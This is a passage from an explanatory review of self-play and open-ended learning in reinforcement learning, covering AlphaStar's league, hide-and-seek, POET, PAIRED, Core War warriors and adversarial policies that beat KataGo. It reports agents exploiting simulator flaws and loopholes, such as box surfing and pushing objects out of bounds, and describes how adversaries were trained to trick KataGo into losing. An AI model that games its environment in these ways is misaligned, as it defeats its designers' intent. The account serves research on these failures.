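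Han and colleagues changed how exploiters started training. Some began from imitation policies that specialised in a particular unit or tactic, while others continued from an earlier exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. The team also gave the main agent a few hand-written rules, such as preparing a defence after seeing enemy aircraft. Late in training, they penalised the main agent for moving too far from its own policy of about 12 hours earlier, which sped up improvement considerably.

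The final agents beat two players of Master rank 11–0 and 13–0, and two of the higher Grandmaster rank 7–0 and 4–1. They played without AlphaStar's camera restriction. In shorter tests, the new exploiters produced a more varied league and stronger main agents than the copied set-up. But much of that variety came from extra human knowledge, so the results do not show that a small league can produce it without that knowledge.

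When Huang and colleagues re-implemented AlphaStar's method, they also found that its exploiters became ineffective late in training. They suspected that a strong agent's weaknesses were too hard to find by searching all possible strategies. In their own system, ROA-Star, some exploiters copied the latest main agent and refined one of its most successful strategies. Others started from the imitation policy and practised human strategies that the main agent carried out poorly. Huang and colleagues also trained the agents to predict the opponent's hidden buildings and units, and rewarded scouting that improved those predictions.

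After ten days of training, ROA-Star's main agent won 44% of games against its hardest opponent from either league, compared with 1% for a smaller copy of AlphaStar. Their average win rates were much closer, at 84% and 70%. The results show that exploiters can stop finding weaknesses while serious ones remain. They do not measure how exploitable DeepMind's final agents were, because the copy was smaller and trained for ten days on one race and one map.

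Huang and colleagues also ran the repeated test that AlphaStar had lacked. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, who were free to look for weaknesses. It finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. None of them found a strategy that beat it every time, although 20 games may be too few to show that no such strategy exists.

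Researchers have continued to look for more efficient exploiters. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), for example, builds on league training and aims to use less data. Other recent work uses smaller StarCraft II tasks. *SMAC-Hard* (2024) reports that many algorithms had almost mastered a popular set of cooperative battles by exploiting the fixed scripts that controlled their opponents. It adds more varied scripts and an option for self-play. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 multi-agent learning algorithms and agents based on language models on HLSMAC, a benchmark focused on higher-level strategy. These tests provide little evidence about whether a full league would keep improving if it ran for longer.

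### Extending human strategies or inventing new ones

League training improved AlphaStar beyond what it had learned from imitation, raising its average rating across the three races by about 2,350 points. But all its learners started from imitation of human play and had to stay fairly close to it, and the exploiters were repeatedly reset to that starting point. DeepMind says the league would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge.

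Two professional players who had advised DeepMind saw something new in AlphaStar's play. Diego Schwimer called it "unimaginably unusual", and Komincz said that AlphaStar had developed its own strategies, though he could still spot weaknesses. These comments are impressions rather than measurements. Han and colleagues counted the units in AlphaStar's published games and found that its Zerg agent used only four types, apart from workers, in all its games against other Zerg players.

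The variety of AlphaStar's strategies also depended on how fast it was allowed to act. Wünsch told Rock Paper Shotgun that before DeepMind tightened the speed limits, AlphaStar often won by executing a perfect attack with one favoured unit. Its strategies became more diverse afterwards. In Vinyals and colleagues' tests, letting agents act faster lowered their ratings, possibly because they devoted more of their training to precise control and less to strategy.

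OpenAI Five is better evidence of invention, because it had no human games to copy. It learned to block creeps by itself, whereas its designers had needed to teach this to their earlier one-on-one program. It also learned to give up some of its own territory in exchange for the opponent's. Both are familiar human tactics, and Berner and colleagues report that its style became more like human play as it improved. It kept some unusual habits, such as moving heroes around the map more often than people do. Analysts tested whether TD-Gammon's opening moves were better than the human alternatives, but neither team reports a similar test of its program's unusual habits.

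## Hide-and-seek, where competition produced tool use and then stopped

AlphaStar started from human games and OpenAI Five had hand-designed rewards, so it is hard to tell how much of their play came from self-play alone. In 2019, another team at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world, with no human games to copy and no reward for using objects. The agents learned to build shelters, use ramps to climb over walls and ride on boxes. After six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy, no new strategies appeared.

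### How learners set problems for one another

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* had set out the idea behind such experiments earlier that year. It gives the example of someone alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this puzzle into Go.

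When agents train alone, researchers have to keep designing new tasks for them, a bottleneck that the paper calls the "problem problem". Competition may remove this bottleneck, because one learner's new strategy is a new problem for the other. Competition also makes learners explore. A learner has no incentive to change a winning policy until its opponent finds a way to beat it, and then the learner has to try something else.

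Hill (2025, *Co-Evolving Complexity*) compared learning opponents with random ones in a small game where an attacker sends units down a board towards four defenders. After 500 training games in which both sides learned, each of four tactics, such as attacking on both flanks, appeared in 81% to 98% of games. When only one side learned, against a random opponent, the same tactics appeared in 9% to 21%. But a random opponent is also weak, so the experiment does not show that the opponent has to keep learning. A fixed but competent opponent might have produced the same tactics.

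According to *Autocurricula*, such sequences may not go on forever. They can cycle, and in a game with few strategies, the players should approach a Nash equilibrium. The paper suggests that humans avoid such cycles because their cultural memory is unusually long.

The paper is less definite about whether the environment sets a ceiling. It says that the environment limits what a lone learner can achieve, and that human culture might grow until it reaches its environment's "carrying capacity". But it says that self-play in very large games, such as Go and chess, seems able to keep producing new strategies. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *MatrixWorld*, read the paper as claiming that the environment limits every such arms race. They point out that tool use will never emerge in a chase without tools. That is hard to dispute, but researchers cannot use it to judge how close a particular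 training run is to its limit.

### Wrestling and kicking

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), two years before the hide-and-seek experiment, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to compete in sumo wrestling, penalty kicks and two running games. For the first 10% to 15% of training, the agents also earned rewards for basic skills such as standing and walking. After that, they were rewarded only for the result. They learned to block, duck and feint, and one sumo wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. Kickers that kept receiving the basic rewards learned to carry the ball towards the goal, a tactic that was easy to defend against.

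Self-play also worked poorly when humanoid wrestlers trained only against the latest opponent. They won an average of 25% of games against wrestlers trained in other ways, compared with 63% for wrestlers whose opponents were drawn from the whole second half of training so far. Agents that trained for a long time also overfitted to their opponent, and their win rates oscillated.

Bansal and colleagues found some transfer when they exposed a sumo agent to simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training. In the weakest wind, it stayed upright for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained to walk without an opponent. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95.

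In *CompetEvo* (2024), the agents' bodies evolved as well, as in Sims's experiment. Some runners grew larger front legs and used them to throw themselves forward. But in all these contests the agents had little to use except their own bodies and, in one game, a ball.

### The rules of the game

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an area with randomly generated walls and rooms, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab and move an object, or lock it in place so that only their own team could unlock it.

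Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 40%, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and nobody received any reward. After that, the hiders received 1 at every step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for going too far outside the play area.

### Six stages

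The agents went through six stages, each a response to the one before:

| Stage | Total games | New strategy | Why it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | seekers chase and hiders flee | only visibility affects the reward |
| Fort building | 25 million | hiders lock boxes together or against walls as a shelter | seekers catch hiders in the open |
| Ramp use | 100 million | seekers move a ramp to the shelter and climb in | seekers cannot get through the walls |
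| Ramp defence | 110 million | hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | ramps make shelters unsafe |
| Box surfing | 380 million | seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | seekers can no longer move the ramps |
| Surf defence | later | hiders lock all the boxes before the seekers can move | seekers can ride any unlocked box |

As in Sims's contests, the reward could not be used to measure this progress. The hiders' reward rose when they learned to build forts, fell when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Baker and colleagues instead identified the stages from changes in how the agents moved and locked objects.

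The hiders needed about 10 million games to learn to defend against ramps, but the seekers then needed about 270 million to find box surfing. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. If they had stopped after 300 million games, they would have reported a plateau at stage four. A long plateau is therefore weak evidence that a game has no strategies left to find.

### Dependence on scale and variety

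The sequence also depended on the amount of computation. With the default batch size (the amount of experience used for each update), the agents needed 132 million games, or nearly 32 billion steps, to reach ramp defence, which took 34 hours. The account of the six stages gives a lower figure of 110 million games, presumably because training runs vary.

Halving the batch size made little difference to the number of games needed. At a quarter and an eighth of the default, the agents did not reach stage four within the allotted number of games, according to *emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the experiment. They might have reached it with more games.

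When Baker and colleagues randomised less of the environment, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes settled for simpler tricks, such as carrying a box as a shield. Learning could also be much slower because of small design choices, such as letting only the agent that had locked an object unlock it, instead of anyone on its team. The agents discovered their strategies themselves, but people had designed an environment that made this possible.

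### Competition compared with curiosity

Agents can also learn to use objects without opponents if they are rewarded for novelty. Baker and colleagues tried a method that counts how often an agent has been in each situation and rewards it for reaching rare ones. When the count covered only box positions, the agents moved boxes around with no apparent purpose. When it covered everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents rewarded for novelty interacted with the boxes less.

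OpenAI concludes that competition will scale better than curiosity as environments become more complex. A larger world gives an agent that seeks novelty more unimportant situations to visit, whereas a hider gains only from changes that affect whether the seekers can see it. But the comparison was based mainly on which behaviour looked more purposeful to people, and it covered only a few forms of curiosity.

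### The transfer tests

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks. They compared these hide-and-seek agents with agents first trained by curiosity and agents that started from scratch.

| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | watch objects move and report how many went left or right | slightly worse than the curiosity agents |
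| Lock and return | find a box, lock it and go back to the start | slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | lock several boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | slightly better than both |
| Blueprint construction | move boxes to marked places | slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | build a shelter around an object | same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower |

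The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had already learned to build shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were entangled. A hider learns to move boxes, choose a site and keep out of sight all at once, and nothing in training requires its network to store these skills separately. To build a shelter around something other than itself, it would need to use the building skill without the others.

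Baker and colleagues think the three small gains came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving objects, not from reusing skills. This is a conjecture, since they did not identify separate skills inside the network. The wind test may have gone better because balancing is almost the same task in sumo and in wind. OpenAI expects skills to become more general when agents have to use them in more varied situations, but this experiment did not test that.

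### Invention or simulator error

Box surfing works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground. A seeker that stands on a box and grabs it can therefore move and take the box with it. A real person could not do this, because pulling on a box while standing on it produces no net force on the person and box together.

The strategy was still an invention in the sense that nobody had planned it, it required several steps in the right order, and it worked well enough to force the hiders to respond. Self-play finds whatever wins under the rules the simulator enforces, whether or not the designers intended those rules. But the fifth stage depended on this flaw and the sixth responded to it, so with more realistic physics the sequence might have ended at ramp defence.

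The agents found other loopholes. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders sometimes took a box and kept running. They also pushed ramps out of the area by exploiting errors in how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. OpenAI says that agents often exploit environments in unintended ways.

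Designers have to decide which of these discoveries to keep. Baker and colleagues penalised agents for leaving the area but counted surfing as a stage, so they influenced the sequence of strategies without choosing the strategies themselves.

### Whether more stages were possible

OpenAI's post says the results suggest that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". The paper also presents the six stages as a sign that competition could lead to open-ended growth in complex enough environments. But it describes the strategies available in this environment as "inherently bounded" and says they will probably not go beyond the six. A variant with food produced only four stages. The experiment therefore shows that competition can produce a long sequence of new strategies, but not that the sequence can continue indefinitely.

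Later studies have reached the known stages faster or more reliably, but none seems to have reported a seventh. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, trained flying agents in an environment with windows instead of ramps. Chasing and fort building appeared, along with new glitches, such as seekers passing through walls at high speed. Kamal and colleagues report that fort building took 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million, but the original 25 million were games of 240 steps each. Their hiders also earned rewards for blocking doors and windows and practised on easier levels first, so the study is weak evidence on whether competition alone would produce forts.

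*AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) used a simpler version of the original game, with one room, two boxes and a ramp, but in a larger area so that agents were less likely to discover uses for objects by chance. When the objects started in random places, only 60% of training runs reached ramp use and 25% reached ramp defence, the last strategy that the environment was known to allow. A run can therefore level off well before its agents have learned everything the environment allows.

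Kanitscheider and Edwards then trained a "teacher" to choose where the ramp and boxes started. They rewarded it for starting positions where two separate predictions of the students' future reward disagreed, a sign that there was still something to learn. The teacher could not aim for a success rate of one half, because a hider's success depends as much on the seekers' skill as on its own. Every run then reached ramp use, and 89% reached ramp defence. Rewarding the teacher for large errors in a single prediction raised the share reaching ramp defence to 100%. In a separate maze task, however, that method favoured situations with random outcomes, where errors are large but there is nothing to learn. Neither teacher led to a fifth stage.

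In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) sped up training by starting some games in the middle. They illustrate the method with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player earns a reward only by winning every round. With ten rounds and random play, this happens about once in 59,000 games (3¹⁰). If the learner practises the last round first, it earns the reward in a third of its games. It can then practise the last two rounds, then the last three, and the total practice needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of tripling with each one.

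In hide-and-seek, this meant starting more games from positions where the predicted results were changing quickly or were uncertain, such as those with hiders already near a box. In another simple version of the game, with one box and one ramp, the agents went through all four stages with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. Chen and colleagues say this version has a known Nash equilibrium, which the agents reached at ramp defence, so faster learning could not add a stage. To get further, researchers would have to change the game, and some have tried letting the environment change along with the learner.

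## Open-endedness research, where the environment changes with the learner

In hide-and-seek, the agents adapted to one another but the objects and physics stayed the same, and the agents eventually stopped finding new strategies. Researchers who study open-endedness want processes that keep producing new things, as biological evolution and human technology apparently have. Many of these researchers use a program to change the environment as the learner improves.

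### Novelty and learnability

Open-endedness is the property of a process that keeps producing things that are both new and learnable to an observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, mazes or policies, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The sequence is novel if

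for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T),

and learnable if

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

In other words, there is always something harder to predict further ahead, and seeing more of the past always makes it easier to predict.

One of their examples is a research laboratory that publishes papers. Suppose each paper adds one result and uses all the earlier ones. A reader's error is the number of unfamiliar results in a paper. Someone who has read two papers finds three unfamiliar results in paper 5 and eight in paper 10, so the papers are novel. Someone who has read nine finds only one in paper 10, so the papers are also learnable.

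A television that shows random noise fails the test because, once a viewer has learned how often each shade appears, every future frame is equally hard to predict. Repeatedly switching to unrelated channels may keep surprising the viewer, but the earlier channels do not help the viewer predict the next one. A game of noughts and crosses between two copies of a program also fails once they play perfectly and stop changing, because no later policy is harder to predict than the current one.

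Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts, who could learn from its play but kept losing to its newer versions. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in its play. It also depends on how long the observer watches, so Hughes and colleagues distinguish systems that are open-ended forever from those that are open-ended only up to some time limit. A system can meet the definition without exploring its whole problem, so it may still have serious weaknesses.

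### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), a program that generates obstacle courses while agents learn to cross them. Each agent controls a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

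POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent. It trains continually and carries out the other steps at intervals:

1. Copy courses whose agents score at least 200, and change the copies at random, for example by raising the stumps by 0.2 units.
2. Give each new course a copy of its parent's agent. Discard the course if this agent scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and favour courses that differ most from earlier ones.
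3. Train every agent on its own course.
4. Try the agents from other courses on each course, and replace its agent if one of them does better.

When there are too many courses (more than 20 in the main experiment), the oldest ones drop out.

Moving agents between courses can help in ways that are hard to foresee. In one run, an agent learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. A copy of it on a new course with small stumps kept stumbling, and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing agent back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

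Wang and colleagues tested whether agents needed this detour through other courses by training new agents directly on courses that POET had invented and solved, using the same learning algorithm. The best scores from five attempts at each course were 17.9 on the one with wide gaps, 39.6 on the one with rough ground and 13.6 on the one with high stumps. The agents had learned to stop in front of obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling.

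A more gradual method did better, but not on the hardest courses. It started agents on flat ground and increased the obstacles step by step towards those of the target course. Agents trained this way often solved courses in the easiest of three groups, but failed on those in the other two. When the researchers turned off transfers between courses, POET solved no courses in the hardest group.

These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because it had already solved all the target courses. Nobody can choose a course in advance and rely on POET to reach it. The gradual method also received only as much training as POET had used on the chain of courses leading to the target, which excludes POET's training on the other courses in the population. But the results show that a learner can stall on a fixed task that it could master by first training on other tasks.

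### Measuring continued novelty

The original POET described each course with a few numbers, such as the height of its stumps, which limited the courses it could create. Its measure of novelty used the same numbers, so it would not work in other environments. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed both. A small neural network calculates the height of the ground at each point, and because this network can grow, it can in theory produce any landscape. The new measure of novelty compares courses by how the agents rank on them.

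Suppose three agents try each course, and the best gets 0.5, the middle one 0 and the worst −0.5. Agent C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

| Course | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stumps | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The distance between the first two rows is zero, so the slope is not a new kind of challenge even though it looks different. The distance between flat ground and stumps is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. This method needs no information about the terrain itself.

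Wang and colleagues then measured progress by counting the novel courses the system had created and solved. A new course counts only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for all the agents produced so far, including retired ones, and if some agent eventually solves it. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The new version's count was still rising when its runs ended at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000.

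The researchers attribute the original's plateau to its limited set of obstacles. The two versions also differed in other ways, but using the new measure of novelty with the old obstacles produced courses no more varied or difficult than before, which supports this explanation. They attribute the later slowdown to harder courses that take longer to learn. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, because a simple walker can cross only so many kinds of ground.

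Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that an agent could keep raising the count forever without becoming capable of anything except mazes, as long as it struggles with each new maze variation before solving it.

### Regret and PAIRED

POET discards many of the courses it generates, based on thresholds that people chose by hand. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) instead train a second learner to design the environments. Researchers specify what can vary, such as wall positions in a maze, and the second learner chooses the settings.

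Choosing the designer's reward is difficult. If the designer earns reward whenever the learner fails, it can build mazes with no route to the goal. One way to prevent this is to limit what the designer can do. In Hill's game, for example, the attacker needs energy to send units, and stronger units require disproportionately more. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, changes the reward instead.

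Regret is the difference between what a policy earns and what the best possible policy would have earned in the same environment. Because the best policy is unknown, PAIRED trains another agent, the antagonist, alongside the main learner, the protagonist, and estimates

regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward.

The designer and the antagonist are rewarded for increasing this difference, and the protagonist for reducing it. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 by reaching the goal quickly:

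| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret | Designer's reward if it just wants the protagonist to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Winding corridor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would wall off the goal. With PAIRED, the unsolvable maze earns the designer nothing, because the antagonist cannot solve it either, and the corridor is the best choice. Once the protagonist matches the antagonist's 0.8 in the corridor, the regret there is zero and the designer has to find another maze.

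Dennis and colleagues show that at a Nash equilibrium of this game, the protagonist's worst-case regret across environments is as low as possible. If some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, and any success is rewarded sufficiently more than any failure, the protagonist will also succeed in all of those environments. They also report that agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar test environments than agents trained on random or purely hostile ones.

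The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on the antagonist. In car-racing experiments that Jiang describes, PAIRED's designer often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The estimate can also be positive when the two agents are equally good, because PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. For example, if each agent solves a maze in one of two attempts, earning 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimated regret is 0.5.

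*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) identifies a problem that remains even if the estimate is perfect. Suppose a maze has two identical doors with the goal behind one, and the agent has time to open only one door. The best policy for that maze opens the right door and earns 1, but an agent that has to guess earns 0.5 on average, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. In a second maze, the agent's regret is 0.3, and practice could reduce it to zero. A designer that always chooses the maze with the highest regret keeps choosing the first, so the agent never practises the second. The equilibrium guarantee covers only the worst case, and learning can stop while the agent could still improve in other mazes.

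### Level replay and ACCEL

A learner can also benefit from adaptive tasks without a trained designer. Prioritized Level Replay, which Jiang helped develop, generates levels at random, stores those where the agent's predictions of its own reward were least accurate, and replays them more often. On seven of the 16 video games in Procgen, which have randomly generated levels, this significantly narrowed the gap between training and test scores compared with choosing levels uniformly.

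ACCEL, a later method, makes small changes to levels with high estimated regret and keeps the changed versions if their regret is also high. Levels therefore start simple and become more complex, as in POET, but a single agent learns them all. ACCEL's agents succeeded in an average of 79% of attempts at mazes designed by people, compared with 69% for an improved form of level replay and 58% for ACCEL without the changes to levels.

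Training one agent for every course can sacrifice performance on the hardest ones. On randomly generated walking courses that met POET's standard for the hardest group, ACCEL's agents succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for level replay. On six sets of obstacles that POET's specialists had mastered, ACCEL's agents had average success rates of 0% to 12%. The comparison is not quite fair to ACCEL, because each specialist had to cross only one fixed version of its course, while ACCEL's agents faced a new random version each time.

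Choosing tasks adaptively can also mislead an agent about how common some conditions are. Jiang gives the example of a self-driving car that gets extra practice on icy roads because they are difficult. If the car cannot see the ice in advance, it may learn to expect ice everywhere and drive too slowly in good weather. Jiang's remedy keeps the extra practice but adjusts what the car experiences, so it learns to act as if ice were as rare as it really is.

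### XLand and AdA

DeepMind used level replay on a much larger scale to train AdA (2023), an agent that learns tasks in XLand2, a simulated three-dimensional world that followed DeepMind's XLand (2021). XLand2 has 25 billion task variants, which combine different landscapes with different games, and training favours those from which the agent seems likely to learn most. AdA also adapts without further changes to its weights, by using what happened in its earlier attempts at the same task.

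According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA learned to handle a growing range of tasks it had not seen in training, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries. But the new abilities began to level off after about a month. A larger network and more tasks each allowed AdA to generalise more widely, so Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limits of the network and the tasks. They conclude that with ten times as much computation, AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended.

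Learning can plateau even with 25 billion tasks, because that many tasks can come from combining relatively few parts. Ten independent choices with eleven options each give about 26 billion combinations. An agent that has learned how the parts work may find little new in another combination.

### Language models as judges and makers of tasks

Regret can show that a task is difficult yet solvable, but not whether it is worth learning. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models can help judge this because they have learned what humans find interesting. They do not consider a language model trained on a fixed dataset open-ended by itself, since an observer who had learned that data would eventually find nothing new.

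OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to choose tasks and write the code for their environments. The model looks for tasks that the agent is almost ready to learn and that a person would find interesting. In principle, this removes the fixed list of obstacles that limited POET. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, point out that OMNI-EPIC works only with simulators that let a program create new environments in code. They also note that its developers tried using video models to judge whether an agent had succeeded, but found them too unreliable.

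Pantè and colleagues use video to choose what agents should practise next. Their method trains a team of agents on a small StarCraft battle, records a game and gives the video to a model that can process video and text. The model also receives the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommends the next task. A separate program matches the recommendation to the most similar name on the list of available battles, in case the model names a battle that isn't on it.

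In one example, the agents had never won, so the battle seemed too hard judging by the win rate alone. The video showed that they had clearly outnumbered the enemy and then lost to its last unit. The model recommended more practice on the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Pantè and colleagues report that their method produced better curricula than a version without video and than methods that score tasks numerically. The method still chose from a fixed list of battles, so it could help agents learn more of what those battles could teach but could not create new ones.

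Models that write new tasks may have limits too. Jiang notes that they have learned from finite data, and warns that a model trained repeatedly on its own output can eventually stop changing.

### Digital Red Queen

Digital Red Queen, from Sakana AI and MIT, tests whether a growing set of opponents can keep producing new programs. The programs, called warriors, play Core War, a 1984 game in which they share a simulated computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions, copy itself elsewhere or search the memory for targets. Core War's language can in principle express any computation, so the game has no obvious limit like POET's list of obstacles.

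In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. The system groups warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and it keeps the best one in each group so that one early success does not crowd out the alternatives. The round's winner becomes an opponent in later rounds. In the full version, each new warrior fights all the earlier winners.

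The researchers first evolved warriors against a single human-written opponent. These warriors were specialists that, on average, beat or drew with only 27.9% of 294 human-written programs. The researchers then ran the full process 96 times from different starting points and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. As the rounds went on, the winners beat or drew with a larger share of them. One warrior that the researchers chose as an example beat or drew with 84.5%.

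A longer history also reduced cycling. When warriors faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest, there were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors loops among the winners. This agrees with the results from AlphaStar's league, but here the players were programs written by a language model.

The warriors' results against the human-written programs became more similar across the 96 runs and changed less from round to round within each run. Sakana AI expected the slowdown within runs, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the growing set of past opponents. It did not expect separate runs to converge, and compares this to the way eyes evolved independently in different animals. The code remained just as varied, so the runs found different ways to write programs that performed similarly.

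The convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. If the trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Part of the convergence may come from the measure, which describes a warrior by its scores against human-written opponents. Two warriors that beat everyone easily would look almost identical on this measure even if they used different tactics. Still, the experiment suggests that an almost unlimited space of programs is not enough to keep behaviour diverse. Every run rewarded beating all earlier opponents, which favours similar all-round strength, whereas POET deliberately favoured new kinds of courses.

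### Has any system sustained an open-ended process?

In 2023 Jiang wrote that "no artificial system has successfully sustained an open-ended process". A year later Hughes and colleagues described AlphaGo, POET and AdA as open-ended, but only to a human observer and for a limited time, which is consistent with Jiang's claim. They put AdA's limit at about a month and expected POET to plateau once its agents could cross every terrain it could generate.

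Enhanced POET (2020) is the strongest candidate among these systems because its count of new courses was still rising when the runs ended. But each run lasted only about 12 days, and its developers expected the count to level off. The 2026 work does not overturn Jiang's judgement either. The video-based method chose from existing StarCraft battles, and the Core War programs became more robust but also more alike.

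No experiment could strictly disprove the judgement, because a system that is still producing new things may stop the next day. Researchers could agree on a practical standard, such as steady progress over a much longer period, but they would also need to agree on what to measure. Jiang notes that existing measures mostly track novelty, while the goal is increasing capability. He lists finding a measure that works across different kinds of task as an unsolved problem.

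## How superhuman Go programs were beaten by trained adversaries

By June 2022, KataGo had played about 57 million training games and was far stronger at Go than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo in most games, even though human beginners could beat that program. KataGo's self-play had nothing like the exploiters that AlphaStar's league had used to look for such weaknesses during training.

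In 2020, Adam Gleave and others trained adversaries against Bansal and colleagues' simulated humanoids. The humanoids performed worse than people would, so the experiment left open whether only weak programs had such flaws. KataGo was a much stronger program.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues used much the same training loop as AlphaZero, except that the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers therefore needed to be able to run the network on any position, but not to see its weights.

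An untrained adversary would lose almost every game to the full program, so its training started against an early version of KataGo that did not search. The adversary moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the strongest network, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 simulations per move.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This stopped working when KataGo used even 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues also blocked the trick by barring KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. They then trained a second adversary against this patched version. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

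| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move. KataGo already plays well above the best humans with 4,096 simulations per move, and running 10 million takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training the adversary took about a million games and 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

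### A beginner that beats a superhuman program

The adversary played more than 2,300 games on the KGS server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. The wins therefore form a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat ordinary amateurs, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary.

Elo ratings cannot describe this loop. A 97.3% win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo rates about 4,500 with just 512 simulations, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. That would put the adversary above 5,100, and the best human would be expected to win fewer than one game in 1,500 against it.

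KataGo's rating is superhuman, but its exploitability at 4,096 simulations is close to the worst possible score of 1. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an adversary that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at this setting averages 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95 per game. KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least about 0.95.

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with the spinning-top hypothesis that play becomes more transitive as skill increases. The hypothesis could still hold closer to perfect play, since a perfect player would not lose to this adversary.

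### The blind spot

In Go, a player captures a group of the opponent's connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The adversary first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. In one game this took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

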